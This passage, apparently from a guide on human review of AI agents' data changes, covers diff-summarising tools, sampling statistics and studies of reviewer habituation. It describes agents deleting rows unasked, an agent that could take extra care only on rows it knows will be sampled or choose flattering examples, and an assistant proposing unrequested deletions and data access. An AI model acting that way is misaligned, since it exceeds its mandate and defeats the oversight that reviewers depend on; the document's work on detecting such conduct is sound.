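| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anne | PhD | 3 | $23,000 | $25,150 | 9.3% | $24,380 |
| Bob | PhD | 4 | $25,000 | $27,250 | 9.0% | $26,500 |
| Frank | PhD | 2 | $21,000 | $23,050 | 9.8% | $22,260 |
| Amber | MS | 6 | $16,000 | $17,440 | 9.0% | $16,960 |
| Tom | MS | 5 | $15,000 | $16,400 | 9.3% | $15,900 |
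| Lucy | MS | 5 | $15,000 | $16,400 | 9.3% | $15,900 |
| Allen | MS | 2 | $13,000 | $13,790 | 6.1% | $13,780 |
| Cathy | BS | 3 | $11,000 | $11,000 | 0% | $11,660 |
| James | BS | 4 | $12,000 | $12,000 | 0% | $12,720 |

Three rules account for every increase exactly:

- Employees with a PhD get 5% more than last year, plus $1,000.
- Employees with a master's degree and at least three years of experience get 4% more, plus $800.
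- Employees with a master's degree and less experience get 3% more, plus $400.

The paper contrasts these with a single rule, that everyone gets about 6% more. This is easier to read, but it is nearly right only for Allen, whose bonus it misses by $10. For the other eight it is off by between $480 and $790. It also hides the fact that Cathy and James got no increase at all, which is probably what a reviewer would most want to know. (The paper's own caption gives the increases as 8–10%, which leaves out Allen's 6.1%. Evidently it is easy to make mistakes even when summarising nine rows.)

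CHARLES looks for such rules in several steps. The user chooses the column that changed, and the program suggests other columns that might explain the change. It fits a straight-line formula to the whole table and clusters the rows by their distance from that line. It then looks for conditions that describe the clusters, such as having a PhD, and fits a separate formula to each. It repeats this for different combinations of columns and ranks the resulting summaries by

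score = α × accuracy + (1 − α) × interpretability.

Accuracy depends on how close the formulas come to the real new values. Interpretability is higher for summaries with few rules, simple conditions, large groups and round numbers. The weight on accuracy, α, is 0.5 by default, so both count equally. A summary with an accuracy of 0.85 and an interpretability of 0.95 would score 0.90, while an exact summary with an interpretability of 0.75 would score only 0.875. This ranking may suit an analyst who wants a general idea of what happened. A reviewer should set α close to 1, because the interpretability score favors large groups and errors may be in small ones.

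A perfect fit can also be weak evidence that a rule is right. The third rule covers only Allen, and many formulas would turn 13,000 into 13,790, including "5% more, plus $140" and "plus $790". The second rule covers three people but only two different bonuses, and a straight line always fits two points. Only the PhD rule has a third point that could have contradicted it. This matters less with thousands of rows, but it still applies to small groups.

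CHARLES wouldn't be able to summarise the customers change, which includes country codes and 40 deletions, because it handles only changes to numbers and assumes that nobody added or deleted rows. It would be more useful if the agent had been asked to raise credit limits by 5% and had treated some customers differently. The CHARLES paper acknowledges that a recovered rule may not be the real reason for a change, since the system works only from the data. The paper demonstrates the prototype on a county's salary records but doesn't report any tests of whether it helps people find errors.

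### Rules that fit by coincidence

A related prototype, described in *Explaining Dataset Changes for Semantic Data Versioning with Explain-Da-V (Technical Report)* (Shraga and Miller, 2023), covers more kinds of change. It uses formulas for numbers, decision trees for categories and short programs for text. In an example with an edited table of films, the tool infers that one new column is the running time divided by 60, that another is the age rating copied from the brackets after the title, and that a film was removed because its running time was missing.

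Explain-Da-V's treatment of deleted rows could help with the customers change. It checks whether the rows had missing values, duplicated other rows or contained outliers, then looks for a condition that the remaining deleted rows share. If all 40 deleted customers had no city, for example, the reviewer could probably tell why the agent deleted them. Nobody had asked the agent to do this, and knowing why it did would make the mistake easier to prevent next time.

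The main measure of the tool's success is validity, the share of rows for which a rule gives the correct new value. On five datasets the authors prepared, with 1,702 changes in total, average validity ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. It was 6 to 13 percentage points lower when they applied the same rules to data they had held back. Earlier programs did much worse on these datasets, but most were built for text and couldn't handle numbers. On an existing dataset of real data-processing steps, Explain-Da-V was only slightly ahead of the best alternative, at 0.82 against 0.78.

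Some of the rules gave the right answer for most or all rows but were still wrong. One new column in a basketball table marked players with a "double-double", which means at least ten in two categories, such as points and assists. The tool's rule required only more than ten assists. This worked for every row because all the players with that many assists also had more than ten points. In the film table, the tool couldn't find the formula for the number of genres and instead offered a decision tree based on the film's rating. The tree was right for 65% of the rows, the best score the tool could find, although a film's rating has nothing to do with how many genres it has.

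Explain-Da-V can also stop searching once a rule's validity reaches a threshold, which Shraga and Miller set at 0.95. On the customers change, a rule that just met this threshold would leave 400 of the 8,000 modified rows unexplained. The tool labels a change "idiopathic" if it finds no explanation, but a reviewer also needs to see the residual, which is the set of rows that an accepted rule gets wrong.

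The Georgia error would not appear in the residual, because the agent treated all 355 rows the same way and the rule "replace Georgia with GE" reproduces every change. Tools that recover rules look for differences in what the agent did, so they would miss that these customers live in different places.

### Clusters with labels

SmartDiff, a commercial product from DataDios, sorts differences into clusters and labels each one (Poduri and Tailor, 2025, *Illuminating Patterns of Divergence*). Fixed rules identify familiar patterns such as rounding and truncation. For other clusters, a language model assigns a label from a list that includes "TimeZoneShift", "CategoricalRemap" and "NullInflation". Each cluster comes with its size and a few sample rows.

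In the customers change, a NullInflation cluster of 60 rows would direct reviewers to the lost credit limits. The country conversions could all fall into one CategoricalRemap cluster of 8,000 rows, which would be less informative than the 180 value pairs.

In the company's tests, SmartDiff grouped 9,986 differences into 13 clusters and 198,302 differences into 16. But the company generated the test data and changed exactly 1% of it, so the number of clusters depends largely on how many kinds of change the company introduced.

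The most striking claim is about the time people need to find the cause of a difference, but the paper gives several versions of it:

| Where in the paper | Compared with | Time without SmartDiff | Time with SmartDiff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract | not stated | 10 hours | 12 minutes |
| Conclusion | other automated tools | 10 hours | 12 minutes |
| Conclusion | manual inspection | 48 minutes | 12 minutes |
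| Discussion | SmartDiff with labels from fixed rules only | 18.9 minutes | 10.8 minutes |

If the figures in the conclusion are right, other tools make people more than 12 times slower than having no tool. The figures in the discussion section are more believable, but they compare two ways of labelling clusters, so they can't show whether clusters are better than a list of rows.

It is also unclear whether people did the diagnosing. The results cover 2,400 clusters, and it would take almost 1,200 hours to diagnose each one twice at those speeds. Poduri and Tailor, who both work for DataDios, write that they "modeled" synthetic user interactions. They also mention expert reviewers and feedback sessions with real users, but don't say how many people took part. Until the company publishes a proper description of the study, the claimed saving is best treated as advertising.

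### One formula instead of hundreds of cells

In a spreadsheet, the rule behind a change is often available as a formula. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi et al., 2026) proposes a "semantic diff", which shows the operation behind a change instead of every cell it affected. If one lookup formula changes 500 cells, the user sees the formula and an explanation instead of 500 highlighted cells. The approach came from an early trial with eight people, some of whom found it impractical to click through a large range of cells to see how the agent had calculated them.

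PISTA, an AI agent for Excel, stops whenever it changes data or makes a decision that affects later steps. At each stop, the user can read the formula and the explanation, ask questions, correct the step, or try an alternative on a separate branch.

Sixteen people tested it, of whom twelve were graduate students and the rest worked in financial analytics. Each did one task with PISTA and another with a basic version of the same agent, which made all its changes at once and then summarised them. The tasks involved formulas and data cleaning, and each had five requirements. The main results were:

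| Measure | PISTA | Basic agent | Significance test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of requirements met | 0.53 | 0.50 | none reported |
| Issues found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 | none reported |
| Depth of explanation | 4.38 | 2.94 | p = 0.015 |

The team measured depth by asking participants to explain what the agent had done and why, then counting the relevant points they made, such as a formula, a specific column or a mistake. Participants also rated PISTA as more helpful and felt more in control. They wrote fewer and shorter instructions with PISTA. The paper gives the average number as 3.18 in one place and 2.19 in another, compared with 4.00 for the basic agent.

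Sabouri and colleagues go beyond their results when they conclude that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in decisions while the agent works, and that better ways of reviewing finished work are not the answer. If they were right, reviewing a data diff would be the wrong approach altogether.

The finished spreadsheets were hardly any better, since a difference of 0.03 is about two or three requirements out of 80 across all the participants. Individual results varied so much that the true difference could be anything from a loss of 24 percentage points to a gain of 30, according to a rough calculation that treats each person's two scores as unrelated. The extra issues found total about six, and the count includes issues that the software detected rather than the participant.

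The clearest difference was in how well people could explain the work. That is valuable because someone who understands a formula is better able to notice that it is wrong. But PISTA had just shown the participants an explanation of every step, so it isn't surprising that they could repeat more of it. The number of points in an explanation also doesn't measure how many errors the person would catch.

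The study also can't separate the effect of taking part from the effect of better information. PISTA users saw formulas and explanations during the work, while users of the basic agent got only a summary at the end. The results are therefore just as compatible with the view that reviewers need a better diff. A fair test of the conclusion would need a third group who saw the same formulas and explanations after the agent had finished. The formulas may not explain much of the difference, though, since only 6 of the 16 participants used the feature that displayed them.

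Some participants trusted PISTA more because they could check each step, and one said this made thorough checking feel less necessary. That could be dangerous, since both versions met only about half of the requirements.

Taking part early does make mistakes easier to correct, because thousands of rows don't yet depend on them. The agent in the customers example could have shown its 180 conversions before applying them. But seeing "Georgia → GE" beforehand would have given a person no more reason to object than seeing it afterwards. They needed to see the US state, which the agent could have shown at either point.

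### Checking the agent's own rule

A reviewer often doesn't need a tool to recover the rule, because the agent already has it as SQL, a script or a table of old and new values. The reviewer should ask for it, but shouldn't assume that it is all the agent did. Suppose the agent supplies a table called country_map with 180 names and codes. The reviewer, or a colleague who knows SQL, makes a fresh copy of the base version called customers_rule and applies the mapping to it:

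```sql
UPDATE customers_rule r
SET country = m.code
FROM country_map m
WHERE r.country = m.name;
```

The next query compares the result with what the agent actually produced:

```sql
SELECT *
FROM customers_rule r
FULL OUTER JOIN customers_new n ON r.customer_id = n.customer_id
WHERE r.* IS DISTINCT FROM n.*;
```

The last line compares entire rows, so the reviewer can't leave out a column. If the mapping explained the whole change, the query would return nothing. Here it returns 100 rows, of which 60 have lost their credit limit and 40 are missing from the agent's version. At 30 seconds each, the reviewer can read them all in 50 minutes.

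The query also finds rows that the mapping would change but the agent didn't. It misses the 500 unconverted names if the mapping lacks them too, so the reviewer still needs the earlier check for countries that aren't on the list of valid codes.

The reviewer should apply only the rules that the task called for. If the reviewer reran every statement in the agent's log, the copy would lose the same 40 customers and 60 credit limits, and the query would return nothing. This would show that the log was complete, but not that the deletions were right. A mapping that the reviewer extracted from the diff has a similar weakness, because it will always match the new country codes it came from.

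Some agents don't follow a rule. An agent that reads customers' e-mails and assigns each customer to a category makes thousands of separate judgements, which no short mapping will reproduce. If thousands of rows are still unexplained after the reviewer has looked for a second and third rule, further grouping will help little, and the reviewer has to check a sample of those rows instead.

In the customers example, the reviewer would read the 180 pairs, split them by whether the address has a US state, and read the 100 residual rows. That would take about an hour and a half and expose all 440 wrong rows. The agent could then add a condition to the mapping so that Georgia becomes US when the state is GA, restore the lost limits, and put back the deleted customers. A diff between the agent's first and second versions should contain exactly 440 rows, or 940 if the agent also converted the 500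 names it had missed.

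## Drawing a sample and knowing what it proves

When grouping leaves thousands of rows unexplained, or hides an error that is visible only in individual rows, the reviewer has to read a sample of the rows and draw a conclusion about the rest.

Factories and auditors have relied on sampling for decades. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the US standards institute NIST, the US military first applied the method to bullets in the Second World War, because testing every bullet would have used them all up. Reading a row doesn't destroy it, but checking everything can take too long, which NIST also lists as a reason to sample.

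### The chance of missing an error

Suppose a share *p* of the changed rows is wrong. A row drawn at random is right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such rows are all right with probability

miss probability = (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The 340 Georgia errors are 4.25% of the 8,000 modified rows, so a sample of 100 rows misses them all with probability 0.9575¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3%. The 60 erased credit limits are 0.75% of the rows, and the sample misses them all 47% of the time. If a single row contains a disastrous mistake, the sample misses it almost 99% of the time.

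| Rows read | Misses all 340 Georgia errors | Misses all 60 erased limits | Misses a single bad row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 27% | 80% | 99.6% |
| 100 | 1.3% | 47% | 98.8% |
| 300 | under 0.001% | 10% | 96% |

The formula is slightly off because a reviewer doesn't draw the same row twice. Each right row that leaves the pile raises the share of wrong ones among the rest. For *N* rows of which *K* are wrong, the exact miss probability comes from the hypergeometric distribution:

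(*N* − *K*)/*N* × (*N* − *K* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *K* − *n* + 1)/(*N* − *n* + 1).

For the Georgia errors this gives 1.26% instead of 1.30%, a negligible difference. The difference matters more when the sample is a large part of the whole. If a change group has 60 rows, 3 of them wrong, and the reviewer reads 30, the simple formula gives a miss probability of 21% and the exact one 12%. The simple formula never understates the miss probability, so a reviewer who uses it is at worst too cautious.

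The size of the change hardly affects these probabilities. A sample of 300 rows is about as likely to catch a 1% error rate in a change of 800,000 rows as in one of 8,000. But that error rate means 8,000 wrong rows in the larger change and 80 in the smaller, so a reviewer who reads the same number of rows for every change accepts more wrong rows in larger changes.

### What a clean sample proves

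If the sample contains no errors, the reviewer can use the same formula to find how large *p* could be. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have seen more than 30 patients without a certain complication. With 95% confidence, a clean sample of 100 rows limits the error share to about 3%, or 240 of the 8,000 modified rows, and a clean sample of 300 limits it to about 1%, or 80 rows.

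The 95% means that a change with more than 3% errors would produce a clean sample of 100 less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the error share is below 3%, because that probability also depends on how good the agent's work usually is. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for including prior knowledge of this kind, and warns that 95% limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions.

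Suppose one in five of an agent's earlier bulk changes contained an error as rare as the erased credit limits, and the others contained none. Before reading any of a new change, the reviewer should put the chance that it contains such an error at 20%. A clean sample of 100 lowers that chance only to about 11%, and a clean sample of 300 lowers it to about 2.5%.

The reviewer also has to decide how many wrong rows to accept. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, which covers audits of companies listed in the US, gives the example of an auditor who can tolerate a 5% rate of departures from an internal control, such as a required signature. A sample of sixty items with no departures is enough to support the conclusion that the rate is within that limit. A reviewer who used the same limit would be tolerating up to 400 wrong rows, more than the whole Georgia error. The auditor can tolerate a higher rate because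 a missing signature doesn't necessarily mean that the payment was wrong, and because the sample is usually only part of the evidence.

Industrial standards offer stricter plans. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Sampling Inspection Procedures, Part 3* (1995) reprints an international standard for one-off deliveries, which resemble an agent's change more than steady factory output does. For a delivery of 3,201 to 10,000 items and a limit of 0.5% bad ones, the buyer inspects 450 and accepts the delivery only if all 450 are good. Under this plan, a change to 8,000 rows with 40 wrong (0.5%) would pass about 10% of the time. The current edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020), still keeps this risk below 10% in most cases. At 5 seconds per row, reading 450 rows takes about 38 minutes.

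### Errors the reviewer doesn't recognise

So far, the calculation has assumed that a reviewer recognises every wrong row in the sample. Reviewer sensitivity, *s*, is the share of wrong rows that the reviewer does recognise. A sampled row then reveals an error only if it is wrong and the reviewer notices, which happens with probability *s* × *p*. The formula becomes

miss probability = (1 − *s* × *p*)ⁿ.

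At a sensitivity of 0.7, a value chosen only for illustration, the chance of missing the Georgia error in 100 rows rises from 1.3% to about 5%. For the erased credit limits it rises from 47% to 59%. The rule of three becomes 3/(*s* × *n*), so the limits on the number of wrong rows rise too:

| Clean rows read | Wrong rows possible if *s* = 1 | Wrong rows possible if *s* = 0.7 | Reading time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
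| 60 | 400 | 571 | 5 minutes |
| 100 | 240 | 343 | 8 minutes |
| 300 | 80 | 114 | 25 minutes |
| 450 | 53 | 76 | 38 minutes |

This adjustment still treats every row as an independent chance to notice the error. That is reasonable for lapses of attention, but not for gaps in knowledge. Suppose 70% of reviewers know that Atlanta is in the US state of Georgia and always object, while the other 30% see nothing wrong with GE. The average sensitivity is still 0.7, but the chance that a reviewer misses the error is 31% instead of 5%. Reading more rows can't bring that below 30%, so a second reviewer who knows the American market would help far more.

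The PCAOB similarly notes that auditors may fail to recognise a misstatement in a document they examine, which would make the procedure ineffective even if they examined every item. For instance, a reviewer who can't see the city column has almost no chance of catching the Georgia error.

Reviewers also object to correct rows. *Statistically and economically based attribute acceptance sampling models with inspection errors* calls this a type I error, and calls accepting a bad item a type II error. A reviewer who wrongly objects to 1% of correct rows will object to at least one row in 63% of flawless samples of 100. In a factory, that could mean sending back a good delivery. With data, someone can usually check the row by looking up the customer, so reviewers should feel free to object when unsure.

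### Drawing the rows at random

All these figures require a random sample, which a query can draw from the diff:

```sql
SELECT o.customer_id, o.country AS old_country, n.country AS new_country,
       o.credit_limit AS old_limit, n.credit_limit AS new_limit, n.city
FROM customers o
JOIN customers_new n ON o.customer_id = n.customer_id
WHERE o.* IS DISTINCT FROM n.*
ORDER BY random()
LIMIT 100;
```

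The query returns different rows each time, so the reviewer should save the first result and work from that.

Many tools list the rows of a diff in key order, so the first 100 lines are not a substitute for a random sample. If the 340 Georgia customers came from a company acquired last year, they could have the highest customer numbers in the table, and the first 7,000 lines would contain none of them.

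Auditors use the term "block selection" for taking a run of neighbouring items. XRB's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 530, Audit Sampling* (2026), which follows the international standard, says block selection is rarely appropriate for conclusions about the whole. It also rules out "haphazard" selection for statistical purposes. In a diff, haphazard selection would mean scrolling and picking whichever rows catch the eye. Taking every 80th row from a random starting point is acceptable, as long as the order of the rows has no pattern that matches the interval.

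The agent must not choose the sample either. If asked for a few representative examples, it will probably pick clear ones such as "Germany → DE", even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. If it leaves out rows it was unsure about, the rows most likely to be wrong have no chance of selection, and the formula no longer applies. XRB requires every item in the population to have a chance of selection.

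A random sample can't reveal changes missing from the list it is drawn from, so random sampling isn't enough if the agent supplied the list of changed rows. XRB tells auditors to obtain evidence that a population is complete before sampling from it, which here means rerunning the diff independently. The reviewer should also draw the sample only after the agent has finished, because an agent that knows in advance which 100 rows a person will read can take more care over those than over the rest.

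### Dividing the reading time

A single random sample gives a deleted customer no more weight than a changed country code. The reviewer can do better by dividing the change into groups, called strata, then reading some in full and sampling the others separately. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling. In the customers example, the rows to read in full are the 40 deletions and the 60 rows in which more than one column changed. The other 7,940 modified rows changed only in the country column.

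One way to spend a little over an hour on the customers change is:

| Part of the table | Rows | Rows to read | Selection | Error it should catch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deleted rows | 40 | 40 | all | unrequested deletions |
| Rows with several changed columns | 60 | 60 | all | erased credit limits |
| Country changes, by group | 7,940 | at most 360 | two at random from each of 180 groups | Georgia and similar errors |
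| Country changes, by money | 7,940 | 100 | weighted by credit limit | errors in large accounts |
| Untouched rows | 111,960 | 300 | random | omissions |

The total is at most 860 rows, or 72 minutes at 5 seconds each, though the deletions will take longer to judge.

#### A few rows from every group

To draw two rows from each group of old and new values, the reviewer can number the rows within each group in random order and keep the first two:

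```sql
SELECT *
FROM (
  SELECT o.customer_id, o.country AS old_country,
         n.country AS new_country, n.city,
         ROW_NUMBER() OVER (
           PARTITION BY o.country, n.country ORDER BY random()
         ) AS pick
  FROM customers o
  JOIN customers_new n ON o.customer_id = n.customer_id
  WHERE o.country IS DISTINCT FROM n.country
) AS numbered
WHERE pick <= 2;
```

(This draws from all 8,000 conversions, but the reviewer can exclude the 60 rows that are on the list to read in full.)

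The "Georgia → GE" change is wrong for 340 of the 355 customers in its group. If a reviewer draws two random rows from the group, both will be right only about once in 600 draws. A simple random sample of 360 rows would be even more likely to catch this error, because the group is so large.

Sampling by group catches errors in small groups that a simple random sample can miss. Suppose the agent had also changed "Congo" to CG in 12 rows. The change looks right in a list of groups, but CG is the code for the Republic of the Congo, and all 12 customers are in Kinshasa, the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, whose code is CD. A simple random sample of 360 modified rows would miss all 12 customers 58% of the time, while sampling two rows from every group would always include two of them.

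Two rows are too few to find an error that affects only part of a large group. If 19 of the 1,900 "Germany → DE" rows were wrong, a random sample of two rows would include none of them 98% of the time. The reviewer could draw more rows from the largest groups, or rely on the weighted sample to add some.

How the agent produced the rows also affects how they should be sampled. *MIL-STD-1916*, a US military standard for accepting products, calls for each lot to contain items of one type, made under essentially the same conditions. Suppose the agent had used a fixed mapping for 7,000 rows and its own judgement for 1,000. A random sample of 100 would include only about 12 of the 1,000. Even if all 12 were right, up to 22% of the 1,000 could still be wrong, so those rows need their own sample.

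A reviewer shouldn't simply add up the limits from separate samples. Suppose a reviewer divides 8,000 rows into four groups of 2,000 and finds no errors in 75 rows from each. The rule of three gives a limit of 80 wrong rows per group, or 320 in total. But because every group was sampled at the same rate, the reviewer can pool the samples into 300 clean rows, which gives a limit of about 80 for the whole change. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three estimates makes them more pessimistic than the 5% level suggests.

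#### Weighting by money or harm

In monetary-unit sampling, auditors draw units of money instead of items, then examine the item that contains each drawn unit. Every unit has the same chance of selection. If the 8,000 modified customers have an average credit limit of 6,000, their limits total 48 million. To draw 100 units, the reviewer adds up the limits row by row, picks a random starting point within the first 480,000, and selects the customer at that point and at every 480,000 after it.

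An average customer has a 1.25% chance of selection, the same as in a simple random sample of 100. A customer with a limit of 240,000 has a 50% chance, and anyone with a limit of 480,000 or more is certain to be in the sample. A clean result limits the share of money in wrong rows instead of the share of rows that are wrong. Here, the wrong rows would hold at most about 3% of the credit, or 1.44 million, with 95% confidence.

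The weights have to come from the before value or from the larger of the before and after values. The 60 customers who lost their credit limits have no limit in the after state, so weighting by the after value would give them no chance of selection. If an agent had reduced limits by mistake, the worst reductions would also be the least likely to appear in the sample.

Money isn't always the right weight. If the country code determines the tax on an order, it makes more sense to weight customers by their orders. For patient records, the reviewer might read every row that mentions an allergy and sample the rest.

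#### Untouched rows

The 500 unconverted country names aren't in the diff, so no sample of it can include them. Similarly, PCAOB says that auditors can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, and have to sample from a source that includes the omissions. To find unrecorded sales, for example, they can start from shipping documents.

For the customers table, that source is the 111,960 untouched rows. The 500 omissions are about 0.45% of those rows, so a sample of 300 has a 26% chance of including none of them. The earlier query for invalid codes finds all 500, so this sample is worth drawing only for tasks that have no such test.

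The agent's source material is sometimes a better place to sample from than the table. If an agent has updated addresses from 2,000 e-mails in which customers announced a move, the reviewer can draw 100 of the e-mails and look up each customer in the after state. This catches addresses the agent missed or copied wrongly. Changes to customers who never wrote won't appear in this sample, so the reviewer still needs one from the diff.

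This allocation helps most with rare errors and omissions. A random sample of the diff of the same size would probably also have caught the deletions, the erased limits and the Georgia error. But it would have missed the 12 customers in Kinshasa 26% of the time and the omissions every time. It would also have included only about 4 of the 40 deletions, enough for the reviewer to notice the problem but not to decide which customers to restore.

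### When a sampled row is wrong

Suppose the 23rd row of a random sample is a customer in Atlanta wrongly given the code GE. Correcting that row and reading on would be a mistake, because one error in 100 rows suggests about 80 among 8,000, and with 95% confidence the true number could be as high as 370.

XRB allows auditors to treat an error in a sample as an isolated slip only in "extremely rare circumstances", and only after further checks have shown with a high degree of certainty that the rest is unaffected. In all other cases, they have to investigate the cause and estimate how much of the whole is wrong. If several errors share a feature, XRB suggests checking every item with that feature.

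The reviewer should therefore stop and find the group, here the 355 rows that had "Georgia" before the change. The agent then corrects its rule and reruns the conversion. A diff between its two attempts shows whether anything else changed.

After that, the reviewer draws a fresh sample from the new diff. The old sample is no longer good evidence, because the agent may have access to the list of rows in it and the new rule may have introduced new errors. *Sampling Inspection Procedures* sets a stricter rule, under which a rejected delivery can return only if the responsible authority agrees and somebody has re-examined every item. With data, a query can re-examine every row when the error has a clear cause.

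Some errors have no common cause. If an agent has sorted 8,000 customers into categories and 5 of 100 sampled rows are wrong for five unrelated reasons, there is no rule to correct. About 400 other rows are probably wrong too, so fixing only those five would barely help. The reviewer can reject the change or have people check every row.

Drawing a new sample without correcting anything raises the chance of approving a bad change. A sample of 100 misses the erased credit limits 47% of the time, so a reviewer who allows three attempts will get at least one clean sample 85% of the time. A second sample is legitimate only under a rule fixed beforehand. The US Department of Defense's *Double Sampling Plan* (1991) gives one such rule. For a batch of 401 to 10,000 items, the inspector checks 34, accepts the batch if none is defective and rejects it if at least four are. If one to three are defective,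 the inspector checks another 34 and accepts the batch only if the two samples together have no more than three defective items.

That plan is designed to reject deliveries with 10% or more defects, so it is far too lenient for the customers table. If 5% of the rows in a change were wrong, as in the 8,000 modifications, the plan would accept the change about 57% of the time.

The department had already begun to move away from plans that tolerate defects in a sample. Liuzza and Pap's *Accept-on-Zero Sampling Plans* reports that in 1986 it ordered "acceptable quality levels" removed from its specifications and made it policy that a sample must have no defects for outright acceptance. *MIL-STD-1916* has the same rule. But such a strict rule can also stop changes that are nearly perfect. If only 8 of 8,000 rows are wrong, a sample of 300 will contain at least one of them 26% of the time.

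For an agent's change, allowing zero errors in the sample is still the better rule. One wrong row often has hundreds of others like it, and rerunning a corrected conversion takes much less work than remaking a delivery of goods. After finding the cause, the reviewer can decide that the remaining errors are harmless.

### Errors that must not happen even once

Limiting the share of errors doesn't protect against a single intolerable error. Suppose one of the 8,000 changes gives a bankrupt customer a credit limit of ten million. The reviewer would have to read 7,600 randomly chosen rows to have a 95% chance of drawing that one. A reviewer who read 450 rows, as in the industrial plan, would miss it 94% of the time. A clean sample of 300 supports the claim that at most 80 rows are wrong, but this row could still be one of them.

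For characteristics where a failure is critical, *MIL-STD-1916* normally requires an automated check of every item or a production process that can't go wrong. Sampling is used only to verify that the check works. If a critical defect turns up, the supplier must hold back the defective items, find and correct the cause, and check all available items.

In a database, the automated check is a query over every row, such as one that finds credit limits that were erased or raised above a set amount. The query may be wrong, for example because of the NULL bug. A random sample of 100 rows has only a 53% chance of including one of the 60 erased limits and exposing the bug. It is easier to erase one limit in a scratch copy and see whether the query finds it.

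Queries can't catch every intolerable error. For example, a new bank account number can have the right format but belong to someone other than the supplier. If an agent has changed 30 account numbers, a person can check each one against the supplier's letter. But if it has changed 3,000 and one is wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 90% chance of missing it.

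## What human reviewers catch, and how to organise their work

The sampling formulas in the previous section depend on reviewer sensitivity, but the value of 0.7 used there was only an illustration. Researchers have measured similar quantities for code, single agent actions and letters on a screen. None of the experiments described here used a data diff, so their results are at best a rough guide to how well someone would review changes to the customers table.

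### Reviewers who see a lot of agents' work

The closest thing to a long-term record comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and review each other's pull requests. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents. Together they wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. The team compared each person's earlier reviews with the later ones, and also compared the first and last tenth of all the reviews, ranked by how experienced the reviewer was at the time:

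| Measure | Early | Late | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews that approved the change | 30.1% | 36.8% | earlier and later half |
| Median time until the review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | earlier and later half |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | first and last tenth |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 | first and last tenth |

Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest didn't change. They don't seem to have become more lenient in general, since the approval rate for pull requests written by humans in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. But this comparison covers everyone who reviewed in a given month and doesn't follow individual reviewers.

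Yu and colleagues offer three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' work was good. A growing backlog may have made them slower and eventually more willing to approve. Or they may have got used to approving and stopped looking closely (habituation).

The team favours habituation because comments fell by 22%, and fell most among the reviewers whose approval rate rose most. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if the agents had improved, equally careful reviewers would have found fewer problems, and so approved more and commented less. The longer wait doesn't distinguish the two explanations either, since it is measured from the opening of the pull request and is mostly time in a queue. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, and they acknowledge that if the agents did improve, approving more of their work was reasonable.

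The comparison of tenths may also partly reflect differences between reviewers. The team seems to have ranked each review by how many the reviewer had already written. Half of the reviewers wrote 17 reviews or fewer, so the last tenth would come almost entirely from a few very active people, who may always have commented less. A separate comparison of each reviewer's earlier and later reviews also found a significant fall in comments, so the decline is probably real, but its size is less certain.

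Other studies of GitHub are less discouraging. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that accepted pull requests by agents were no more likely than those by humans to contain changes that later caused bugs. That fits the first explanation, although reviewers may have kept the worst changes out. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on human-written code, so they weren't approving everything by reflex.

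A company that reviews data changes can collect the measure that Yu and colleagues lacked by having somebody recheck a few dozen random rows from each approved change a month later. The results would show whether a rising approval rate comes with more errors. This matters more for data than for code, because faulty code often crashes, whereas a wrong country code in a customer's record may go unnoticed until the next invoice.

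Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that people left recorded reviews on agents' pull requests about as often as on other people's. In projects that received both kinds, 69.9% of agents' pull requests and 69.2% of humans' had either no recorded review or only reviews by agents.

However, people were much less likely to review agents' work without AI. Among pull requests that received any review, humans alone reviewed 8% of those by agents, compared with 25% of those by human authors. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as requests to fix something. Duma and colleagues counted a silent approval as no review, so the 70% includes changes that somebody may have read carefully.

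This ambiguity is easy to avoid for a data change. The reviewer can record which rows they read and which they objected to, and the company can store that list separately from any agent comments.

### What people approve when an agent asks

We can rarely tell from a pull request whether the reviewer should have refused it, but we can in an experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports one in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of e-mails and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested.

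One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They allowed 40.3% of the unrequested ones:

| Unrequested action | Share who allowed it |
| --- | --- |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 35% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% |
| Read private messages | 35% |
| Buy a lounge pass for $25 | 32% |
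| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% |

Many people would welcome the phone call. Excluding it, the share is 32%, which is still high for such an easy task. The prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested, so participants didn't have to stay alert for a rare event. They took about 8 seconds per action, compared with the 5 seconds per row assumed for the customers diff.

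These figures don't directly measure how sensitive reviewers are to errors, because some participants may have noticed that an action was unrequested and liked it anyway, and no real timesheets were at risk. The result applies best to errors that are already visible in the totals. About a third of Yan's participants allowed an action described as "permanently delete an old work timesheet", and a reviewer who reads "40 customers deleted" is in much the same position.

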